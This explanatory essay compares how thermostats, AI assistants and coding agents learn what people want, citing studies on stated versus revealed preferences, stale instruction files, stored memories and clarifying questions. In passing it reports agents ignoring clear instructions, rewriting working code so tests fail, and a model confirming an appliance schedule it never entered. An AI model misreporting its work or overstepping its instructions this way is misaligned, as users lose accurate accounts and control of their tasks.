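A thermostat that keeps the hold will be wrong in nearly a third of these homes, compared with more than two-thirds for one that imposes a setback. If either mistake loses 64 points a day, keeping the hold loses about 20 points a day on average and imposing a setback loses about 44. Asking the household could be better than either policy. A question that always got the right answer would avoid the 20-point loss, so it would be worth asking unless it annoyed people a great deal.

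The 31% depends heavily on the assumed error rate, which can't be determined from the number of thermostats on hold. In each row below, 65% of all thermostats are on hold, and 90% of the households that want a constant temperature use a hold.

| Households that want a constant 70°F | Households wanting a setback that are on hold | Chance that a household on hold wants a setback |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 10% | 5% |
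| 50% | 40% | 31% |
| 17% | 60% | 77% |

To find out which row was right, a manufacturer would have to ask some households what they wanted, even if it had settings from a million homes. In Pritoni and colleagues' survey, 39% of owners couldn't program their thermostats. That gives a rough idea of the error rate, but some of those owners may have wanted a constant temperature.

Other behaviour can help distinguish the groups. Suppose that, among households that keep their thermostat on hold, half of those who want a setback turn the heat down by hand at night, compared with 5% of those who want a constant temperature. A household that turns the heat down at night then has an 82% chance of wanting a setback, so it would be reasonable for the thermostat to offer to schedule one.

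### Options the user didn't know about

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually assumes not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". This inference works only if the speaker knows the word "all". Similarly, a thermostat can treat a hold as a rejection of schedules only if the owner knew how to enter a schedule.

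Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a system is wrong about the options a person considered. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the expensive one because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

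In their model, a person who wants θ chooses option *c* from a set *C* with probability:

P(*c* | θ, *C*) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c′*))

Here *r* is how good an option is for that person, and the sum covers every option *c′* in the set. Adding an option the person never considered changes the sum and may change the preferences a system infers from the choice.

Suppose households are again split evenly between those who want a setback and those who want a constant 70°F. Each group rates the other's preferred setting four points below its own and no heating ten points below its own, and β is 1. If people choose between a schedule and a hold, only about 2% of those on hold want a setback. But if they don't know how to enter a schedule, they are choosing between a hold and no heating. Nearly everyone then chooses the hold, so about 50% of those on hold want a setback. A system that wrongly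 assumes they considered a schedule will put that figure at about 2%.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four small grids containing lava. They compared the reward a robot earned when it was wrong about which routes were available with the reward it would have earned if it had known. Each row below averages 24 cases, and a negative number means the error increased the robot's reward.

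| Robot's error about the person's options | Could the person choose the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Makes both errors | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Makes both errors | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. When the person could choose the best route, the average loss was also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues proved that harmful and helpful errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first.

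The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which lost 24.7 points. In one example, a person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk further and through more lava, when they wanted the opposite.

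Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a broad set of possible options, because leaving out real ones makes such extreme mistakes possible. This is sensible when the person's options are unknown, but it doesn't help the owner who can't program a thermostat, because the mistake in that case is counting the schedule among the owner's options. A better model would allow for the chance that the owner didn't know about the schedule. The laboratory tests of thermostats show that this chance varies greatly from one design to another.

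Feedback on results can reduce the need to guess which settings people considered. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), a user can mark a stretch of unwanted behaviour and indicate what was wrong with it, such as a simulated car changing lanes too often. The system generates similar examples in which the other details vary, learns to recognise the problem and penalises it in further training.

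The method corrected faulty rewards in three simulated environments, but the researchers also simulated the users, who followed a fixed rule for what to mark. With this method, the father with the Nest might have marked the cold days after his daughter left and explained that the lower temperature had been for her. A real user would still have to notice the problem and identify its cause.

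## What people tell AI assistants compared with what they choose

People can instruct an AI assistant in ordinary language, so they don't have to find a hidden button or choose eight numerical weights. But they still have to know what they want and put enough of it into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

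An assistant could learn from what people choose instead of what they tell it. Three research teams compared the two approaches in 2026, using choices between lotteries, requests for help with email, and ratings of chatbot answers.

### Written instructions and lottery choices

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267 of them, after excluding people who wrote useless instructions or pasted in text. Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices as they did so.

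Next, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from the written instructions. The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that an AI predicted correctly. People had reason to choose carefully, because their bonus depended on a lottery that either they or one of the AIs had picked. Nobody told them that their new choices would also be used to test the AIs, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

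| Information given to the AI | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71% with instructions and 74% with choices is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a question in 13. It looks larger compared with the 65% that the AI achieved without knowing anything about the person, because instructions added six points to that and choices added nine.

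Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard questions or from those designed to expose inconsistent choices. Two choices from the easy questions were not enough, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

Claude's own instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so text can convey the information. Claude wrote an average of 1,546 characters and people wrote 239. Some people may have been unable to describe their preferences in more detail, and others may have decided that a small bonus wasn't worth writing more, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

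The advantage of choices was greatest for people who often showed the Allais pattern. For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so standard expected-utility theory implies the same preference in both pairs.

People had four opportunities to show this kind of reversal or its opposite, and three-quarters did so at least once. For those who never did, instructions and choices worked about equally well. For each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices.

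Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Choosing carelessly could also produce reversals, but careless choices should have misled the AI that relied on them. Carelessness therefore explains the pattern only if the same people wrote even worse instructions.

People were also bad at judging which method would work better for them. Before seeing the new lotteries, they decided whether to give an AI their choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate method, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked the method they expected to do better, so the problem was in their expectations.

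They probably knew more than that result suggests. A single question changes a person's match rate by almost eight points, so when the two methods are nearly equal, luck often decides which one scores higher, and even someone with perfect insight would sometimes seem to have picked the wrong one.

### Why people want help with email

People may also choose readily but explain their choices badly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who regularly handled work email to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented requests and picked the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The 16 requests covered every combination of four factors: whether the request was urgent, whether it was hard to answer, whether the sender was important,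 and whether it was routine or new. Participants then ranked the four factors by importance.

People ranked urgency first, but the requests they picked correlated with effort (about 0.6 across the 16 requests) and not with urgency. They wanted help with replies that were hard to write, whether or not the deadline was close.

People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so Lai and colleagues go too far in calling this a complete inversion of people's preferences. The reasons people gave immediately after each choice were even more accurate. About 20% mentioned urgency, 15% mentioned the complexity of the reply, and another 13% said that a task was too simple to need an AI. The last two are both about effort, and together they outnumber urgency. Urgency dominated mainly when people looked back at the end, with 66% mentioning it.

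A correlation can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. Some people may want an AI's help with urgent email because it is fast, while others avoid it because they won't have time to check the draft. Everyone who named urgency would then be right about themselves, even though the average showed no effect. The deadlines were also imaginary, so nobody felt the pressure that might make them want help with a real one.

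To estimate how much accuracy would be lost by relying on what people said, the researchers compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. A rule based on what people said, with 40% of the weight on urgency and 30% on effort, was right 57.7% of the time. Giving all four factors equal weight did slightly better, at 58.9%. A rule based on people's choices, with no weight on urgency and 55% on effort, was right 61.3% of the time.

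This comparison gives the last rule an advantage, because that rule's weights appear to come from the same choices it was used to predict. The first rule also turned a near tie in the rankings into a clear lead for urgency. The experiment is good evidence that effort matters, but weaker evidence that people are badly wrong about their own preferences.

### Stated priorities and ratings of chatbot answers

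The largest of the three comparisons uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 of its participants, who lived in 35 countries. They first rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, helpful, creative, safe and so on. Then they asked their own questions, and up to four of 21 AI models answered each one. The participants rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100.

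Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how they measured the attribute. One method used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. People's priorities had almost no connection with how much they rewarded these features. The average effect was 0.08 rating points, indistinguishable from zero.

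The other method used the perceptions of other participants. For example, people who cared more about creativity might give higher ratings to models that others had found creative. The average effect was 0.93 points. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, so people weren't simply rewarding models that everyone liked.

The text features are crude, which may explain much of the difference. For example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words to approximate "factual and informative". An answer full of dates can still be wrong, and someone who cares about facts has no reason to reward a wrong answer. The perceptions also have a weakness, because they describe a model's average performance rather than the particular answer a person rated.

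The initial survey didn't ask about length, yet length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on average. People whose written feedback on other conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, and those who asked for longer ones rewarded it more. This pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

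Someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length about six points less weight than someone who made no requests about length, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. Few people asked that often, and a typical difference between people in how often they asked changed the weight by only 0.78 points.

These requests barely helped predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that ignored individual differences was right 65.8% of the time, and adding the feedback raised its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

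But the test put personal information at a disadvantage. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is too few to measure individual tastes well. The program that searched their feedback also missed about four out of five requests about length, mostly indirect ones such as a wish for more examples.

### How the three gaps differ

In each study, the researchers tried to predict which of two options a person would prefer, so guessing would be right half the time.

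| Study | What people stated | Accuracy without personal information | Accuracy using statements | Accuracy using behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Instructions for choosing lotteries | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| Lai and colleagues | A ranking of four reasons for wanting help | 58.9% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The importance of seven attributes | 65.8% | 65.6% to 65.8% | 65.8% to 65.9% |

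Ellis and Huang measured how well people put what they want into words. Lai and colleagues measured how well people explained choices they had already made, and Chen and colleagues measured whether abstract values correspond to concrete features of an answer. A person can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, someone may know exactly why they chose each lottery but write a poor instruction, or sincerely value accuracy without realising that long answers look more accurate to them.

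Only the lottery experiment clearly supports learning from an individual's choices. The successful rule in the email study pooled everyone's choices, so its success is evidence about people in general. In PRISM, a person's own past ratings helped about as little as their stated priorities did.

### Whether choices are the right standard

All three teams judged statements by how well they predicted behaviour. This standard is easiest to defend for the lotteries, where people could win or lose real money and didn't have to describe anything. They also had little reason to choose what sounded respectable. By contrast, Lai and colleagues suspect that some people named urgency because it sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

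But if an AI is judged by how well it matches what people choose, a mistake that people repeat counts as a preference. Suppose someone misreads a complicated lottery the same way in both halves of the experiment. An AI that copies the mistake gets full marks, while one that follows a sensible written instruction instead loses marks.

The Allais pattern raises the same difficulty. If people learned that the second pair was a scaled-down version of the first, some might want to change one of their choices. Others might say that they value certainty, in which case there is nothing to correct. Ellis and Huang did not ask people for this informed judgement, which would have shown whether their choices needed correcting. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what the person says differs from what they choose, for example because of a bias towards immediate rewards.

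Ratings are easier to distort than choices with money at stake. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer answers that agree with them and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. In PRISM, people also perceived longer answers as more factual. Someone who wants accurate answers but gives longer ones higher ratings may be making the same kind of mistake as Bernheim's Norma, who wanted one fruit but took the box that held another. An assistant that learned from this person's ratings would give longer answers without becoming more accurate.

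Still, many people who favored longer answers in PRISM may have been right to do so, since the median answer was only 57 words long.

Instructions can also cover situations that past choices don't. For example, a traveller who has never been offered a 20-hour layover can still tell an assistant to rule one out. The lottery experiment barely tested this advantage, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones.

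When choices and instructions conflict, neither is a reliable guide. In the lottery experiment, their predictions disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Each question had two options, so when the predictions disagreed, exactly one was right. The three-point difference in match rates therefore implies that choices were right in about 56% of the conflicts and instructions in 44%.

AI models also differ in which source they follow. When Ellis and Huang supplied both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who has supplied both wouldn't normally know that switching models could change which one takes priority.

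### Mistakes in real delegated work

In everyday use, an assistant can also fail by ignoring a clear instruction, which is easy to mistake for the user having misstated what they want. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between software developers and AI coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to or corrected the agent's actions, and to classify the causes.

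The most common identified cause, at 36% of episodes, was an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Only 15% involved an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. In one such case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The cause was unclear in another 27% of episodes. These percentages are approximate, because researchers who checked a sample agreed with the model's classification of causes 72% of the time.

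*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that supplied part of the data, includes a case where an agent clearly ignored an adequate instruction. A user asked the agent to edit a file, and it began installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

The 15% figure probably understates how often requests are incomplete, because Tang and colleagues could count only problems that developers complained about in the conversation. Developers who don't quite like a result may fix it by hand, or accept it without realising they could have asked for something else.

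People may also discover what they want by watching the agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people complete 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent that they could interrupt. Some asked it to buy toothpaste and thought to name a brand only when they saw what it was doing. Such corrections can come too late, because an agent can finish a purchase before the user objects.

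### Standing instructions that go out of date

An instruction can be correct when someone writes it and wrong a month later. Many developers keep a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session, such as where things are and how to test the program, but they often don't update the file when the program changes.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 software projects for references to code that had since disappeared. The search flagged at least one such reference in 23% of projects, but only 1.3% of all individual references, so the rate depends heavily on the unit counted, as it did with the Facebook settings. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were actually out of date. The search also missed some errors because it ignored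 anything developers had added to a file after its first version.

Estimates of how often people revise these files vary. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 files had never changed, though half were no more than about four months old. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), developers had revised 67% of the files written for Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither figure shows how many files were wrong, because a file that never changes may still be accurate.

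Coding agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file even when they notice the problem. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might require progress messages to appear on the screen while the code recorded them in a log. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

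The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project then failed its own tests. Xu and Wu attribute this to training that ranks a user's instructions above anything a model reads while working. That ranking protects users from malicious text hidden in files and web pages.

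Adding one sentence to the user's general instructions, which gave existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%. That was the right outcome here because the researchers had decided that the documentation was out of date. But if a team had documented a new convention and not yet updated its code, the same sentence would make agents repeat the old convention. The more dependable part of the remedy is the request that agents report each conflict, which they did in all 160 runs.

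Outdated instructions can also waste effort without affecting the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports on 732 runs across three real cases. In one case, the instruction file listed a command for tests in a folder that had moved, and agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests, although the computer reported that the command had succeeded.

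The agents usually recovered and fixed the bug. Sonnet needed about two more steps per run than with a correct file, an increase of a third. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same error. Some of the Californian households similarly overrode the same thermostat schedule every evening without changing it.

The harm from an outdated line depended on the task. In another of the three cases, the file listed an outdated location for some code, but no agent went there because none of the tasks required it. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected extra effort only for Sonnet with the test command, so an outdated line may do no harm for months.

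### Memories that people did not write

A developer can read an instruction file, but many assistants also save memories of their users, often without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports no detectable user request behind 96% of the ChatGPT memories it examined. These memories influence later answers, so they act as a specification that the user never entered.

Some of what AI assistants remember about users is wrong when it is first stored. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two AI agents that keep long-term records of their users. Of the agents' proposals that users never accepted but that remained in memory, between 86% and 100% appeared as confirmed information. If an assistant suggests a vegetarian restaurant and the user changes the subject, a later session might treat vegetarian food as a settled preference.

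Some of what people tell AI assistants is true for only a short time. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions complained that the companions remembered things that no longer applied, such as a cold from weeks earlier. One user thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood.

An assistant may have to infer that a memory no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant shouldn't suggest a bicycle route that week.

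The researchers wrote 400 such cases and tested models available in early 2026. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55% of the time. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, it correctly said no in 69% of cases like the broken leg, where one change indirectly affects something else. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, it challenged that assumption in only 14% of these cases.

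Deleting the old memory would work only until the leg heals. The father whose Nest thermostat learned from his daughter's visit had the same problem. Both systems needed information about how long the change would last.

Preferences also change, and *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described new experiences they were planning and rated six preferences that each experience might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some ratings would have moved anyway, since people don't answer identically every time.

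Even so, if a person has one such event every two weeks, and each independently has a 17.5% chance of shifting some preferences, there is a 92% chance of at least one shift within six months. An assistant that saved the person's preferences at the start would probably have some outdated ones by the end, although a few might have changed back.

Li and colleagues tested 25 AI models on conversations with simulated users whose preferences had changed after an event. Each question had five possible answers, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 53% correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, which made the test harder than ordinary use. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have by chance.

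Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points. These models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event. Some of those inferences would be difficult for a person too. One simulated user enjoyed open-ended philosophical discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct advice. Many people who get that job would still enjoy the discussion, so an assistant told only about the promotion would have to ask what she wanted.

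## How an AI assistant can find out what its user wants

Many people fail to get what they want from a thermostat, which has a few buttons and a clock. Their difficulties are partly a good guide to how people will fare with an assistant that can book flights and rewrite programs, but an assistant also differs from a thermostat in ways that remove some errors and add others. The comparison is therefore not enough to show that people will do worse with an assistant, or that the assistant should work out what they want instead of taking each instruction literally.

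### How far the thermostat comparison holds

Much of the trouble with thermostats came from entering the setting. *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026) points out that schedules and setpoints don't match how residents describe their aims, such as spending less on electricity or staying comfortable. An assistant that accepts ordinary language avoids most of this trouble.

In *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (2025), Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn had a language model ask householders for the eight settings that their energy system needed, including when they left home and the lowest temperature they would accept. The best version stored 88% of the settings correctly. It got 97% right when the answers were clear and 79% when they were vague. If errors were independent, an 88% success rate would mean that all eight settings were correct for only 36% of households.

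Current models should do better, because the ones tested were small and older, and the scoring was strict enough to count "OXFORD" as a mistake for "Oxford". The more important limit is that another language model simulated the householders, and its instructions already contained the right settings. The test therefore measured how well the interface recorded a known preference, which is different from helping a household that has never thought about its minimum temperature to choose one.

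Newer systems also act on the answers. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes an agent that takes a plain-language request and schedules several appliances itself. This is less common for heating. According to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), the main studies of comfort mostly offer advice, analyse feedback or model behaviour, and few control the temperature directly.

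An assistant can use context that an ordinary thermostat lacks. With access to a calendar, it might notice that somebody works at home on Wednesdays and ask whether to heat the house then. It can also explain how the heating works to someone who asks for 80°F hoping to warm the house faster.

But an assistant's explanation may not match what it does, whereas a furnace normally follows the setpoint on its thermostat's screen, even if the display is confusing. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested five models that scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly stated that the deadline was 6:30, then started the appliance half an hour too late to meet it. In another set-up, a program had to pick out the model's commands from its written text. Claude failed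 half the time, and in most of its failures with a single appliance it confirmed a schedule without having entered one.

An assistant's work can also be harder to judge than the temperature of a room. In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people reviewed an AI's answers to everyday requests. Only six noticed that an answer broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed that an answer contradicted its source. People will probably miss more such mistakes when the requirements are only in their heads rather than in front of them.

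Stating preferences in ordinary language doesn't help people who misjudge what they will want later. Someone who chooses a January bedroom temperature in October has to predict what will be comfortable, whether they press a button or type a sentence. Because an assistant's tasks are so varied, its users must also predict what they will want from things they have never bought or done.

### Four kinds of missing preference

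*ACCORD* (2026) tests how well AI agents handle preferences that a user's first request leaves out. It uses 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks, and a language model plays the user. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent satisfied every preference of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
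|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | A shoe size the user mentions only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | A king-size bed, though a smaller one would do | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible as first stated | An upgrade under $150 when none exists, though the user would pay $200 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed on seeing an option | Carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe, which the user had never heard of | 0.23 | 0.65 |

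The agent satisfied all of a user's preferences in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. The other models, including GPT-5.1, did no better on either measure. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the exact rates.

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent that missed one still got partial credit. If a miss earned half a point on average, a score of 0.93 would mean that the agent missed about 14% of flexible preferences, not much better than the 20% of fixed preferences it missed when shopping.

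The low score for preferences that form during shopping also calls for caution. The 100 tasks contained only about 35 such preferences, and the simulated user would reveal one only if the agent mentioned the exact feature. A general question might remind a real shopper of a friend's shoes. Still, questions about a feature can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist until the shopper learns of that feature, so the agent has to show the shopper something first.

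Telling models to ask more didn't solve the problem. In one version of the test, each model had to decide explicitly before every step whether to consult the user. This made little difference to the stronger models, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%. An assistant therefore needs some way to tell which questions are worth asking.

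### When a question is worth asking

For decades, librarians have dealt with incomplete requests. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "reference interview", in which a librarian treats a reader's first request as provisional and asks questions to find out what the reader needs.

Decision theorists approached the problem by calculating the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, and reports that Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues published early work on having language models question people about their preferences.

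In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask users about their preferences. They start with a complete user profile, generate questions that the profile answers, and delete the answers one at a time. The model learns which questions to ask to recover the missing information, but it still has to decide whether an answer would be useful enough to justify interrupting the user.

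Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the rule as a formula. An assistant should ask question *q* if:

Σ P(*y*) V(*y*) − V(now) > *c*

An assistant should ask its user a question when it expects the answer to improve the result by enough to outweigh the burden of interrupting the user. To calculate the expected improvement, the assistant estimates the value of its best action after each possible answer, averages those values according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the expected value of the best action it could take without asking.

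Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight. One ticket costs $1,000 but has a 20-hour layover, and another costs $1,150 with a short stop. The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the traveller would pay $400 to avoid the layover and a 70% chance that they don't mind it at all. The losses below are measured against the better ticket for that traveller.

| Ticket | Loss if the traveller minds the layover | Loss if the traveller doesn't mind | Expected loss |
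|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, long layover | $250 | $0 | $75 |
| $1,150, short stop | $0 | $150 | $105 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to buy the $1,000 ticket, with an expected loss of $75. A correct answer would remove that loss, so asking is worthwhile if the traveller would pay less than $75 to avoid the interruption, as is true of nearly everyone.

Multiplying every amount by ten would raise the question's value to $750 without changing how certain the assistant is about the traveller. Dong and colleagues therefore object to assistants that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A 30% chance of error may be fine when choosing a film but unacceptable when choosing a medical treatment. In their tests, the formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost.

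A question is worth less if people answer it inaccurately. If the traveller has a one-in-five chance of misjudging how they will feel about the layover, following their answer leaves an expected loss of $36, so the question is worth $39 instead of $75. Asking about a familiar preference, such as an aisle seat, should therefore be more useful than asking about an experience the traveller has never had.

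The formula also needs a realistic penalty for interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes the number of questions, and adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or have little value. A long question about something the user has already explained would therefore incur a larger penalty than a short, useful one. The penalty should also reflect timing, because a question asked before the assistant starts may take a few seconds to answer, while the same question an hour later can interrupt the user's other work.

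### Asking beforehand or correcting afterwards

An assistant can sometimes act without asking first and let the user correct the result. *ACCORD* didn't allow this, because the task ended when the agent made a purchase, but many real actions are easy to undo.

Suppose the traveller could exchange the ticket without a fee, but doing so would take $5 worth of effort, while answering a question would take $2 worth. If the traveller always notices a long layover, buying the cheap ticket and waiting for a correction leads to an average loss of $1.50, which is less than the loss from asking. But if they notice only half the time, the average loss rises to about $38, because they won't correct a mistake they haven't seen, and asking is much better.

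Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that chooses between asking the user a question and going ahead, leaving the user to correct the result. It considers several things the user might mean and simulates how the user would respond in each case. It asks only if the simulations favor asking. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, while the other methods in the comparison asked more.

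When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer in the usual way, it asked very few questions. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning mostly to improve its answer, and little of it to check whether it had understood the request.

They also tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepared meals for people with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had not encountered before. A model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than the new method, so how an assistant uses the answers matters as well as how many questions it asks.

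Part of the advantage came from good defaults. The assistant's score fell from 56% to 49.5% when it had no examples of other people's preferences, so knowing what people commonly want can replace some questions. The drawback, as with thermostats, is that someone with unusual tastes has to notice the default and object. All these users were simulated and answered when asked, so the experiments don't measure how often real people would answer.

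### Questions can make people check less

AI companies already design their products to ask users questions, and Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic documentation of this. The researchers tested how such questions affect the people who answer them. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions before each answer. Two of the three answers broke one of the requirements the participant had been given.

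In one scenario, participants had to arrange for a new door lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer from the assistant could follow that preference and still miss the deadline.

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing its answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no different, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

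This is partly reasonable, because the questions let the assistant tailor its answers, so those participants had less to change. But they were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the answer that a question had covered, and less likely to mention the broken requirement when they asked for changes. The questions seem to have reassured people about details the assistant had never asked about.

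Asking users questions can make them less likely to catch mistakes in the answer, an effect that the formula for deciding whether to ask usually leaves out. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a requirement, and users catch six out of ten such mistakes without questions but only four out of ten with them. Uncaught mistakes would rise from 4% to 6% of all requests. To be worthwhile, the questions would have to prevent an equally harmful problem in more than 2% of requests. They may well do so, but a satisfaction survey can't establish whether they do.

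The participants' decisions about the apartment were also hypothetical, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. On the other hand, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often checked details when using AI.

### Showing people something to react to

Concrete suggestions can reveal preferences that a direct question misses. Popowski and colleagues tested this with 400 Americans who designed their own social media feeds. Everyone first described the posts they wanted to see. Half then wrote a second description with guidance on what to consider, and the others answered questions from an AI interviewer.

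The interviewer asked about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then what makes a good post, and offered examples as it went. One person had asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer found out that this meant northeast Ohio. Another wanted sports news only about American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, but the feed based on that person's first description had been mostly about soccer.

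Participants compared the feed from their first description with the one from their second.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

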